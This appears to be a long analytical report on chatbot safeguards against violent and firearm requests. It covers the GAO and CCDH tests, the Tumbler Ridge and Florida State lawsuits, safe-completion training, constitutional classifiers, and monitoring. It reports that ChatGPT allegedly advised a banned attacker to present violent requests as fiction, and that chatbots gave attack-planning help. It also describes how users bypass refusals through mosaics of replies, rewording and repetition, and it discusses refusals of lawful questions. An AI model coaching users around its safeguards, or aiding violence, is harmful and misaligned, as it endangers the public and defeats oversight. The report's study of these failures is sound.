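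A conversation can also fail without any bad replies, if the user combines acceptable ones into what Glukhov and colleagues described as a mosaic. A reviewer who grades each reply separately would pass them all. GAO's finding that the chatbots put together existing information fits this explanation, but the published results do not show how much of the ChatGPT plan came from the three poor replies and how much from the other 322.

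Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, described one company's analysis of more than 300 prompts in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). About a third of the replies were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh did not name the company, though the number of prompts suggests it was OpenAI. If these proportions are right, the investigators received roughly 100 refusals and still got what they wanted. Much of the plan may then have come from replies that the company considered harmless or safely redirected.

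OpenAI's count also depends on how much of the conversation its reviewers considered when grading each reply. As Brinsa quotes it, the company's rule is that a model should refuse when the context indicates "illicit intent", even if it could properly give the same information in another context. Giving an ordinary fact can therefore be acceptable by itself but break the rule when it follows a request for help with an attack. If the investigators' refused prompts were still part of the conversation, some later replies that look harmless should have counted as failures, and monitoring whole conversations would help detect them. Monitoring would not help if the investigators had started a new conversation, which may have contained no sign of their purpose.

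A refusal rate shows how often a safeguard acts, and a company needs that figure to find out whether the safeguard works at all. To learn whether it protects anyone, the company also has to do as GAO did and judge whether the combined answers from a long exchange meet the user's original aim.

### How the companies replied

In its letter to GAO, Anthropic did not dispute the general finding that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said that it could not verify GAO's results, and it objected to the comparison between models. It also said that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes that any one of them can fail.

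Brinsa responds that layers help only if they examine different things. If every layer tries to judge whether the user means well, a convincing liar can get past all of them. This is a fair criticism of layers that read only the user's messages. It applies less to a check on the chatbot's answer, although such a check is weaker against a plan spread over many ordinary answers.

A safety filter can also use information about a customer's account. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said in its reply that it has separate moderation policies for paying American customers, whom it treats as a lower risk than free or foreign users. GAO's investigators were paying customers. Payment ties an account to a bank card, which could help the police after a crime, but it is poor evidence that a user is harmless. A householder with a free account might therefore face a stricter filter than an attacker with a paid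 subscription.

Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said that their products had improved since. The same prompts would probably work less well now, because companies often fix weaknesses they know about. But GAO's investigators had already found that one set of prompts no longer worked, and they got round the problem by improvising. Only a new covert test could show whether the improvements would prevent that.

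Walsh thinks the difficulty goes beyond a few faulty replies. He told FedScoop that working out the cause behind a question "is currently beyond this technology". This agrees with the theoretical point that a filter cannot tell apart people who send it identical text. But his claim somewhat understates what chatbots can do when the text contains signs of a person's purpose, which another undercover test examined.

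### Ten chatbots and a violent teenager

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested ten chatbots together in November and December 2025. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists them as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, bombings of religious buildings and assassinations.

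The testers presented themselves as planning violence before they asked practical questions about weapons and places to target, according to *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*. ASIS, an association of security professionals, says the prompts contained clues such as racist remarks, antisemitic ideas and the vocabulary of incels, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. A chatbot that took the earlier messages into account should have refused the practical questions.

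CCDH reported in March 2026 that eight of the ten chatbots had helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and My AI refused more often than they helped. Claude also discouraged the user from violence in 76% of its responses and often suggested a crisis line.

DeepSeek ended one reply with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", as quoted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, which carries CCDH's summary. Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

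The test produced just over 700 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, or about 70 per chatbot if CCDH divided them evenly. The difference between Perplexity and Meta AI would then be about two responses. Chance alone could move Claude's 76% by about ten points in either direction, and perhaps more because responses within a scenario are likely to be similar. But the gap between Claude and Perplexity is much too large for chance to explain.

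These figures are little evidence of whether rewording defeats a refusal, because the test measured whether a chatbot would connect signs of violent intent with a later practical question. When Perplexity answered, it had not previously refused.

In the firearm example, the right response to a practical question also depends on an earlier message. The chatbot should answer the householder's question about recoil even though it refused the previous one, but it should refuse a similar question from a boy who has just described a planned shooting. An intent classifier could tell the two apart only if it scored the whole conversation and gave more weight to the boy's threats than to the householder's interest in a pistol.

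The CCDH test cannot show whether Claude made that distinction. A chatbot that refused every question about weapons would also score well, and so would one that refused them only from children. To rule out these explanations, testers would have to ask the same final questions from adult accounts with no signs of violence and count how many the chatbot answered. A large difference in refusal rates between the two groups would show that it was using the earlier messages. If it refused both groups equally often, it would have earned its good score by also refusing people with lawful questions.

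The products have also changed since the test. OpenAI now has stricter firearm limits for teenagers, so ChatGPT may give a 13-year-old's account different answers. ChatGPT's score could therefore improve even if it has not become any better at connecting one message with another.

CCDH campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, so it has an interest in alarming results. It linked its findings to the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account before the shooting. CCDH's head, Imran Ahmed, has been warning audiences that chatbots endanger children. "Social media broadcasts to billions, AI whispers to one," he told a conference in April, according to AFP's *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help* (2026).

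This does not make the results false, and a rate from a fixed set of scenarios is better evidence than a few alarming screenshots. But CCDH wrote the scenarios and decided what counted as help. Both a reply that names a well-known public building and one that recommends a weapon for an assassination could count as help, although they differ greatly in how much they add to what the user could already find.

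### A rifle question without a stated plan

Unlike CCDH's testers, the Mother Jones reporter who asked ChatGPT about rifles gave no sign of planning to kill anyone, so his result is harder to judge.

His test could expose a failure only to the extent that his messages contained warning signs that an attentive shop assistant would also notice. A chatbot that recommends a rifle after a user has described a massacre has clearly failed, but if the user has only asked about rifles, the same recommendation may be what the company wants hunters and sports shooters to receive.

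A single reporter's exchange is also a very small sample, and journalists have more reason to publish a disturbing conversation than a dull one. One exchange can still show that a chatbot can give a particular kind of reply, which helps a company find weaknesses. To find out whether such replies are common, testers would have to repeat the question many times and include people who ask it for ordinary reasons.

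### Fixed requests and persistent testers

In their audit at McGill University, Steel, Owen and Bridgman gave every chatbot the same request, so differences between the products cannot come from differences in the task. GAO's report cannot be used to rank the chatbots, because GAO tested each one on only one of the two scenarios and concealed their names.

Claude refused every version of the McGill request and was one of the two most cautious chatbots in the CCDH test, but GAO's investigators still got what they wanted from it, as they did from the other chatbots. The tests covered different subjects, and Anthropic may have changed Claude between them, but a simpler explanation is that GAO's investigators persisted. They kept going for hours and changed their approach whenever the chatbot refused. An audit with a fixed set of requests measures how a chatbot responds to someone who asks and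 then accepts the answer.

The two measurements are useful for different risks. The user in the fixed tests resembles an angry teenager who asks once and gives up, and in those tests the choice of chatbot made a very large difference. GAO's result suggests that the choice mattered less for a patient attacker, since the safeguards of all four chatbots failed in less than half of the time allowed. Ranking the products by refusal rate would misrepresent how well they withstand such an attacker.

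GAO is nonpartisan and did not single out any company, so it has less obvious reason to exaggerate than a campaign group. Hassan's question still influenced the result. She asked how people could misuse AI, which a test can answer by finding one method and stopping, without measuring how often ordinary attempts fail. She called the report proof that the threat was "no longer theoretical" and announced hearings for the new year. The test supports her claim that misuse is possible, but it does not estimate how many attackers would succeed, or how many would have succeeded without a chatbot.

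### The missing customer

The GAO, CCDH and Mother Jones testers all posed as people planning violence. None posed as a nervous first-time buyer who wanted a lawful pistol and had already been refused. Their tests can detect dangerous answers but not false refusals. A company would therefore improve its results in all three by making its filter refuse every question about guns, including legitimate ones.

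Testers could use Everytown's recommendations for answering first-time buyers and new gun owners as a standard for testing chatbots. Everytown campaigns for stricter gun laws, so its recommendations are unlikely to favour gun sellers. An undercover tester could pose as a first-time buyer and then as a new owner, and record whether the chatbot gave the recommended advice, refused outright or simply recommended a gun.

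Testers could then add the wording of the firearm example. After a refusal, some would explain, truthfully within their role, that they were adults who wanted to protect a home, and others would ask only about recoil. A third group would repeat the original question unchanged, to allow for chance. If the explanation produced more answers than the repetition, it would be having some effect on the safety filter. If only the recoil question succeeded, testers would have got an answer by asking for less, and the original question would still be refused.

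## Records of real conversations before shootings

Undercover testers have to guess how someone planning an attack would talk to a chatbot. Lawsuits over two shootings have made parts of some real conversations public. In one case, the conversations went on for more than a year, far longer than any staged test, and continued after the company banned the user.

These records are selective. Although a tester can publish every reply, journalists' sources and opposing lawyers choose which parts of a real conversation the public reads.

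### The two Tumbler Ridge accounts

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at a nearby secondary school, wounded 27 people and killed herself.

OpenAI had banned her eight months earlier, according to a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then examined it. OpenAI closed the account for breaking its usage policy but did not tell the police, because it had found no "credible and imminent planning". Mother Jones (2026) reported that employees had debated whether to alert the police before the company's leaders decided against it.

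The attacker also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public.

In September 2026, Mother Jones published the first public description of what the two accounts contained. Its author, Mark Follman, had earlier posed as a would-be attacker on ChatGPT. In *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports that Follman had reviewed "significant portions" of the attacker's chat history. According to Follman, the attacker told ChatGPT about the ban, and it explained why OpenAI had flagged her messages and suggested that she present violent requests as fiction.

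ChatGPT still refused some of her requests, but Follman said she got round the refusals by repeating her prompts or changing them slightly. In one exchange, ChatGPT declined to produce a scenario about an attack on a college campus, then produced it after she made a one-word change of the kind it had suggested.

The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) points out that the magazine did not disclose its sources, but the magazine's central claim has since gained support. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports that an amended complaint, filed on 8 December by survivors, victims' relatives and the British Columbia government, quotes the chat logs and describes the same suggestion. The two accounts are not independent, since both rest on the same conversations. However, OpenAI also has the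 logs and could easily expose an invented quotation.

ChatGPT's explanation of the ban may have been only a plausible guess, like the one Bryson received about his refused laboratory question. Such a guess can still help a user if it happens to be right.

Presenting a request as fiction could help the attacker get an answer and keep her account from being flagged again. If Follman is right, it sometimes got her an answer. We don't know whether it also protected her account, because OpenAI has not told him whether its systems ever flagged it. If they didn't, the fictional framing may have avoided detection, or the company may have set the threshold too high to catch much violent talk of any kind. If the systems did flag the account, the company failed in how it responded, and the rewording explains little of that failure.

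### The lawsuits and OpenAI's reply

The first seven lawsuits, filed in April 2026, accused OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a defective product. The plaintiffs said that ChatGPT had neither challenged the attacker nor directed her to real-world help (Michigan Public, 2026). In September, people who were present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*), bringing the total to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia filed its own suit in California later that month. Its attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

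The two sides agree that OpenAI flagged and banned the first account without telling the police, but they disagree about why. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for reporting. According to the amended complaint, a specialist team at OpenAI urged the company to report the account, and its leaders refused because handing over the logs would have exposed them to enormous liability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police, and O'Leary wrote that the company would now report such an account under its revised criteria.

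OpenAI first contested where the cases should be heard. By mid-September it had filed dozens of motions to dismiss them, Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Its lawyers argued that any legal action belonged in British Columbia, according to Proctor (2026) in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

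On 7 December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), relaying a report by the technology site TechCrunch, gives the main arguments. The company denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. It also accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, and said ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

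The comparison with a psychotherapist fits some of the conversations better than others, because a therapist listens to every patient, whereas nobody at OpenAI reads most chats. But people at OpenAI did review the first account, so the company cannot say that only a machine had processed it. It can still argue that the attacker had not threatened an identifiable person.

If a user presents real plans as fiction, the company's reviewers have less reason to believe that anyone is in danger, which weakens the case that they should have warned somebody. The plaintiffs can answer that ChatGPT suggested presenting them as fiction, so the company should not benefit from it.

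### How both sides can use 1,800 refusals

OpenAI's count is good evidence that ChatGPT did not go along with everything the attacker asked. The 500 recommendations of professional help are also directly relevant to the allegation that it never directed her to any. A complaint made up of the worst replies cannot show what a typical reply was like.

Both figures could be accurate and the plaintiffs could still be right that ChatGPT gave her dangerous help, because the count of refusals doesn't show how many forbidden requests it answered. With 1,800 refusals, it would have answered 200 such requests if she made 2,000, or 4,200 if she made 6,000.

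Repetition makes the count even harder to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that she repeated every forbidden question until she got an answer, and always got one on the sixth attempt. The 1,800 refusals would then have come with 360 answers. ChatGPT would have refused 83% of her prompts, yet she would have obtained everything she wanted. OpenAI's review of the GAO test has the same problem, because it graded replies one at a time.

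A high count may even help the plaintiffs. They can argue that repeated refusals are a pattern the company should have noticed, and that if OpenAI could count them for a court, it could have counted them while she was still using the service. The argument is weaker if many of the refusals were unrelated to violence, and the total does not separate them by subject.

The plaintiffs claim that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. OpenAI disputes this and says that ChatGPT gave the attacker a series of safe completions, which answer the harmless part of a request and leave out the dangerous detail. According to OpenAI, she then wrote that she disliked the newer updates and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%.

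If so, the updates probably made ChatGPT less useful to her. But she may have taken her questions elsewhere, in which case the safeguard did more to protect OpenAI's service than the public. She also didn't stop using ChatGPT altogether. According to the complaint, it sent her its last message on the day of the attack, in a conversation about the timing of school shootings.

Researchers could use the full logs to answer part of the question about rewording. For all the requests that ChatGPT refused, they could compare how often the attacker got an answer by repeating the request unchanged and how often she got one by altering it. If altered requests succeeded much more often, the changes probably mattered, but if the success rates were similar, persistence and chance would explain most of her success. The one-word change that Follman describes is not enough to tell, because ChatGPT might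 also have answered the original prompt on a second try.

Even then, the researchers would have to check whether each altered request was still for the same content. The complete logs may not become public. On 3 December a judge refused to seal the complaints as a whole and allowed only narrow redactions, but Bot Mutiny reports that the parties still had to argue over the full chat history.

### Florida State University

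On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Futurism reports that the accused, a 20-year-old, had asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting, how to operate a control on his weapon and what ammunition to use.

The published allegations concern answers that ChatGPT gave him, and none describes him getting past a refusal. On that evidence, he asked ordinary-looking questions rather than rewording refused ones. New gun owners ask how their weapons work and which ammunition to buy, and a politics student might ask how a country reacts to shootings. A filter that judged each message separately would have had little reason to block most of these questions. They look more worrying together, particularly if he also talked to ChatGPT at length about suicide and mass shootings, as the lawsuits allege.

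Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a woman's lawsuit, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of one of the victims argued in a separate filing that the free speech protections of the US First Amendment do not cover OpenAI's conduct.

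The claim that the company could not have known is stronger for a question about ammunition than for a long series of conversations about killing. The claim would also be harder to make about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because OpenAI had already banned the attacker for her violent messages.

The Florida case is closer to the firearm example in one respect, because the gunman's alleged question about ammunition, like the householder's question about recoil, was a request for ordinary facts that a shop assistant would supply. If ChatGPT failed in Florida, it failed to connect the gunman's questions with the rest of what he wrote.

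### What two shootings leave out

Both sets of conversations became public because somebody killed people. No court would have collected the chats of people who disguised violent requests in the same way but harmed nobody, and nobody would have a record of a would-be attacker who dropped the plan after a refusal. The cases therefore cannot show how often people reword refused requests, how often rewording works or how many of the people who do it are dangerous.

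It is even harder to tell whether an answer changed what happened. The most specific allegation in the Tumbler Ridge complaint is that ChatGPT helped the attacker fix a problem with a homemade gun part that she is believed to have used. That is better evidence of influence than a conversation about past shootings, because it links an answer to the attack. But she might have found the same help elsewhere, or gone ahead with the attack without it.

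The attacker may also have had help from a person. American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy. They say she chatted with the attacker for months, gave her advice and agreed to livestream the attack. If the charge is true, ChatGPT's influence is even harder to separate from other influences. A court can decide who was responsible in a single case, but its verdict will not show how much chatbots contribute to violence in general.

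### What ordinary users do after a refusal

Large collections of logged chats avoid the problem of choosing cases by their outcome. Researchers could use them to count how many people reword a refused request, complain or leave, but have done little of this. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) notes that studies of how people respond to refusals have paid little attention to how often people encounter them.

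The closest large study is about requests for fiction. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of about 4.8 million conversations with ChatGPT. Users received free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Deshmukh and colleagues extracted 275,635 requests for stories and linked those that looked like edited versions of one another.

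They also had a program label what each revision changed. It recorded about 67,000 changes to the plot, but only about 24,300 changes of wording that did not affect the story's content. These counts cover all revisions, not only those that followed a refusal.

A user may revise a request after a refusal without trying to get round it, for example by toning down a scene or changing a character's name. A user who sends no further version may have given up or moved to another service, and researchers cannot tell which from the logs. The conversations also used older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and o1-mini. Many of the refusals probably concerned sex, since 43.5% of the story requests were explicit.

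The logs also suggest a limit to monitoring whole conversations. When the researchers could identify an earlier version of a story prompt, it came from a different conversation 94.2% of the time. People who revise a request often start a new chat, so a filter that checks only the current conversation misses the first attempt. This figure, too, covers all revisions, most of which may have had nothing to do with refusals.

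The method would probably have missed the firearm exchange because it excluded prompts of fewer than 20 words and linked two prompts only if they shared much of their wording. It therefore detects repeats and small edits much better than a change of question, such as from choosing a handgun to comparing recoil.

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a smaller study of undergraduates' chats, shows a range of reactions to refusals but does not measure how common each one is. About 7% of the labelled turns were refusals that students had learned to expect, and these came from ChatGPT's stated limits, not from safety rules. One student asked ChatGPT to answer a job interview question in its own voice, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked for advice on answering the question, received an outline and went on to get a sample answer. Another student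 asked it to compare two pages of a colouring book. It replied that it could not see the images, and the student typed an insult and left.

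## Tests of safeguards that rely less on wording

Users can get round a safeguard that depends mainly on wording by quickly rephrasing their request. AI companies have also developed safeguards that judge the answer, the whole exchange, the user's history or the user's age. These still interpret text, so wording matters, but rephrasing usually helps the user less.

### Judging the answer instead of the question

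*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) illustrates a weakness of refusal training with two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3 model answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

Their alternative, safe completion, trains a model to give as much help as the rules allow while leaving out dangerous details. In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples of full answers to harmless requests, general guidance on restricted subjects, and refusals that give a reason and offer alternatives when even a partial answer would be unsafe.

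In the second stage, the model writes replies to requests, and scoring models mark each reply from 0 to 1 for safety and from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. A serious breach of the rules lowers the safety mark more than a minor one does. The helpfulness mark rises if the reply does what the user asked or offers a useful alternative. The reward is the product of the two marks, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. The table uses invented marks for a disguised request for dangerous instructions.

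| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Instructions with some steps missing | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| General overview | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Under safe completion, the overview earns the highest reward. Disguising the request does little to change this, because the dangerous steps are the same whatever reason the user gives. A good disguise can turn a refusal into complete instructions under refusal training, but under safe completion it should produce only an overview, which is much less useful to someone who wants to act on it.

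Disguising a request still helps the user. The scoring models read the request along with the reply, so a convincing cover story may affect their scores. OpenAI's rules also require the model to refuse even general information to a user who clearly states an intention to cause harm, so someone who hides that intention gets the overview.

Multiplying the marks also has a drawback, because training can then favour a riskier reply. If the scoring models treated some useful detail as a minor breach, a reply marked 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety would earn more than the perfectly safe overview.

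OpenAI rewrote its rules on crime to suit the method, replacing a test of whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing with a test of whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A user who asks how car thieves work may now get a broad overview of well-known techniques.

### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusal training and one with safe completion. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, the first OpenAI product to use safe completion. The test used about 9,000 requests on sensitive subjects from real ChatGPT traffic. Each model answered every request four times, and another model graded the replies.

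In the matched pair, safe completion made replies safer when the user's purpose was unclear and left safety about the same for plainly harmless and plainly malicious requests. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about crime, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points for unclear requests and 10 for malicious ones. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the matched pair is better evidence of the method's effect.

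GPT-5's unsafe replies were also less dangerous than o3's. On 620 requests related to biological weapons, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. An attack success rate would not show this improvement, because it counts a vague unsafe answer the same as a detailed one.

OpenAI also had people compare replies to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, without telling them which model had written each reply or giving them the company's rules.

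| | Matched model, refusal training | Matched model, safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than its rival's reply | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The gain in helpfulness is much larger than the gain in safety, and the human ratings are better evidence for it than the automated scores. The automated grader used a four-point scale that assigned 1 to a bare refusal and 2 to a reply with only safety advice. Safe completion raised the average score on malicious requests by more than a point, but this may be largely due to adding advice and alternatives to refusals. The grader counted helpfulness only for safe replies, so the increase doesn't mean that the model gave more dangerous help to people with malicious requests.

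Apart from the pyrotechnics example, the published comparisons do not measure how much a user gains by disguising a request. Researchers could measure this by disguising the same forbidden requests for both matched models and grading the answers against the original aim, as Golchin and Wetter did.

Safe completion can also disadvantage honest specialists. GPT-5 declined to give the figures that o3 had supplied for the pyrotechnics question, and instead suggested consulting industry standards, manufacturers' data and a licensed professional. It also offered to draft a checklist of questions for a supplier. A professional who already had the data would lose little, but a student with a real exercise would not get the answer.

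Safe completion also does not solve the mosaic problem, because a reply can be safe by itself and still supply one piece of a dangerous whole. GAO's investigators obtained a viable attack plan from ChatGPT in 2026, although OpenAI had introduced safe completion the year before.

A householder asking about handguns would probably get a useful answer under this method. Naming a few common pistols makes harm little easier when a shop assistant would do the same, so the model should answer. If the rules did restrict recommendations, it could still explain how size, weight and recoil affect a choice, and add advice on training and locked storage. The user would get the recoil comparison without having to ask a narrower question. This is a prediction from the rules, because Yuan and colleagues published no separate results for lawful gun questions.

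*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It adjusts a model's internal numbers during writing, aiming to make refusals more useful, with an explanation and constructive alternatives, without changing whether the model refuses. So a householder whom the model wrongly refused would still not get a recommendation, and a user who successfully disguised a request would still get an answer.

### Classifiers trained on written rules

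Safe completion changes the model that writes the answer, but a company can also improve the separate programs that check the answer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that begins with a written list of harmful and permitted kinds of content, which the company calls a constitution. Developers generate large numbers of artificial examples from the list and train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the reply as the model produces it.

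The reply classifier can block forbidden content produced in response to a disguised request, while the request classifier checks for attempts to bypass the reply classifier. When a new threat appears, the company can revise the list and generate new examples. Varied examples of the same forbidden content make the classifiers less dependent on any one phrasing, and a large amount of harmless text helps limit false alarms.

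As Glukhov and colleagues described, a classifier that checks a reply in isolation can still miss content written in a code that the user and the model share. Perez and Sharma (2026) addressed this problem in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an "exchange classifier", which reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it.

Reading whole conversations takes more computing power, so the new system first runs a lightweight classifier on everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally demanding one. In a hypothetical case where the first check uses 1 unit of computing power per message, the second uses 100, and 2% of messages are passed on, the average is 3 units per message, compared with 100 if the second check ran on every message.

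The system also uses probes, which are simple classifiers that take as input the internal numbers the model already calculates. They need little extra computation, and they may partly avoid the weakness that Ball and colleagues proved for small filters. If the model decodes a hidden message that a separate filter could not, some trace of it may appear in those numbers.

Perez and Sharma report that the complete system used one-fortieth as much computing power as their basic exchange classifier. This figure compares two safeguards, so it does not measure how much computing power the system adds to each chatbot reply.

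Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system in search of a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden requests. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would have given.

This is good evidence against universal jailbreaks, but it doesn't measure what share of attacks the safeguards blocked. A method that got detailed answers to seven of the eight questions would have missed the testers' target, but could satisfy someone who needed only one of those answers.

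The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, or one in 2,000 items. If every refusal were a mistake and the same rate applied to the million firearm questions in the worked example, the filter would wrongly flag about 500 people instead of 10,000.

But that rate may not apply to firearm questions, because most traffic has nothing to do with weapons. Suppose one message in 1,000 is about guns, and a filter refuses half of those messages and nothing else. Its overall refusal rate is also 0.05%, but someone who asks about guns has only a 50% chance of getting an answer.

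Anthropic has used these classifiers mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed instructions on making such weapons, and the instructions are often recognisable as dangerous. But a lawful handgun buyer and an attacker may want exactly the same information, so good results on chemical weapons do not show that a classifier would handle gun questions well.

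A company could write firearm rules that forbid instructions for building an untraceable gun but permit advice on choosing, storing and maintaining a lawful one. A classifier trained on those rules should allow both the handgun question and the recoil question. If the company instead copied OpenAI's vague ban on help with weapons "procurement" into its rules, the training examples could label every buyer as a wrongdoer.

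An exchange classifier might also block the recoil question, because it would evaluate that question together with the refused one. A safeguard that is harder to get past by rewording can also make it harder for users to resolve a mistaken refusal by rephrasing their question.

### Watching conversations and accounts

Monitoring can use evidence from outside a single exchange. When OpenAI bans an account, it may also ban the user's other accounts. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company announced on 30 October that ChatGPT would be more cautious with information a user could misuse if that user's recent chats suggested possible violence.

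Of these safeguards, monitoring is the most likely to distinguish between people who send the same question, because their earlier chats may differ. It would not help if an attacker had revealed nothing in those chats or, like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, had opened a second account that the company had not linked to the first.

Monitoring may also wrongly flag the people with the strongest reasons to ask about self-defence. Someone whose former partner has threatened to kill them might truthfully explain this before asking about a handgun. The explanation would mention a particular person, a fear of violence and a wish to buy a gun. A classifier could easily rate it as more alarming than the question alone, so the explanation would make a refusal or a human review more likely.

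OpenAI has published no error rates for its monitoring. It said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, about two a day, but gave no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). According to Bot Mutiny, the company also did not break the total down by outcome or place, or publish how many chats it ended or how many accounts it paused or banned.

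A total of 200 police referrals could mean that monitoring found 200 dangerous people, or that it found very few and reported many harmless ones. An increase would also be ambiguous, because after Tumbler Ridge OpenAI changed its criteria for calling the police. To judge the system, outsiders would need to know how many flags reviewers dismissed, how many bans users overturned on appeal and how many referrals the police considered justified. They would also need an estimate of how many dangerous users the system missed, which is much harder to get.

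OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. It has promised to include anonymised examples and relevant data but has not committed to publishing error rates.

Gun owners have begun to worry about who reads their questions to chatbots. Edwards (2026) raised this concern on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, in *Could Asking ChatGPT About Guns Put You on Law Enforcement's Radar?* Everytown wants a human to review conversations that involve both firearms and signs of self-harm or violence. Knighton (2026), in *Now Everytown Is Going After AI Chatbots*, distrusts the group's definition of violence because self-defence is violent but lawful.

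Knighton accepts some monitoring. He thinks gun owners should work with the AI industry on the problem, and he approves of the link between his daughter's account and his own, which would alert him if she talked about self-harm. But he objects to treating self-defence as a warning sign.

One ordinary question about a pistol should not meet OpenAI's threshold for calling the police, but it is harder to rule out that a reviewer will read the conversation. Reviewers have limited access to users' information, but OpenAI has not disclosed how often their reviews are needless. Banned users can appeal, but users whose conversations were read and then dismissed have no decision to appeal and may never know about the review.

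### Stricter rules for teenagers

*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, along with the change to its monitoring, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems that they could misuse. The limit applies even if the question looks harmless and the account shows no sign of violent intent. OpenAI already tried to prevent ChatGPT from helping minors obtain weapons, according to *ChatGPT pourra désormais refuser certaines questions pourtant anodines sur les armes* (24matins, 2026), so the new rule extends an existing one.

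Teenagers can still ask for help with preventing violence, calming a confrontation or reaching a trusted adult. The changes were due to begin within a few weeks of the announcement, and OpenAI has not published tests of how well they work.

Under this rule, giving a reason for a question, whether true or invented, does not help a teenager get an answer. A teenager can still get round the rule by hiding the fact that the question concerns a weapon, or by appearing to be an adult. OpenAI estimates age from signals such as a user's behaviour and keeps updating the estimate. Adults whom it wrongly treats as teenagers can confirm their age through Persona, an outside company, but OpenAI has not published how often it makes this mistake.

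If the householder's account were wrongly placed in the group for teenagers, ChatGPT would probably refuse the handgun question. It might also refuse the recoil question if it classified the comparison as practical information about weapons. Rewording the questions would not correct the mistake. The householder would have to prove their age to a third party to learn something that a shop assistant would tell them, and a gun owner already worried about surveillance might prefer to go without the answer.

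The rule is less of a burden on actual teenagers in one respect, because American gun dealers cannot lawfully sell them handguns. It is more of a burden on those who hunt or shoot at targets under an adult's supervision. A 16-year-old who wants to understand recoil before a first lesson at a range has an ordinary reason to ask. Another might have found a gun at home and want to know how to avoid an accident. ChatGPT could tell that teenager to leave the gun alone and fetch an adult, but OpenAI has not explained how it distinguishes safety advice from restricted practical information.

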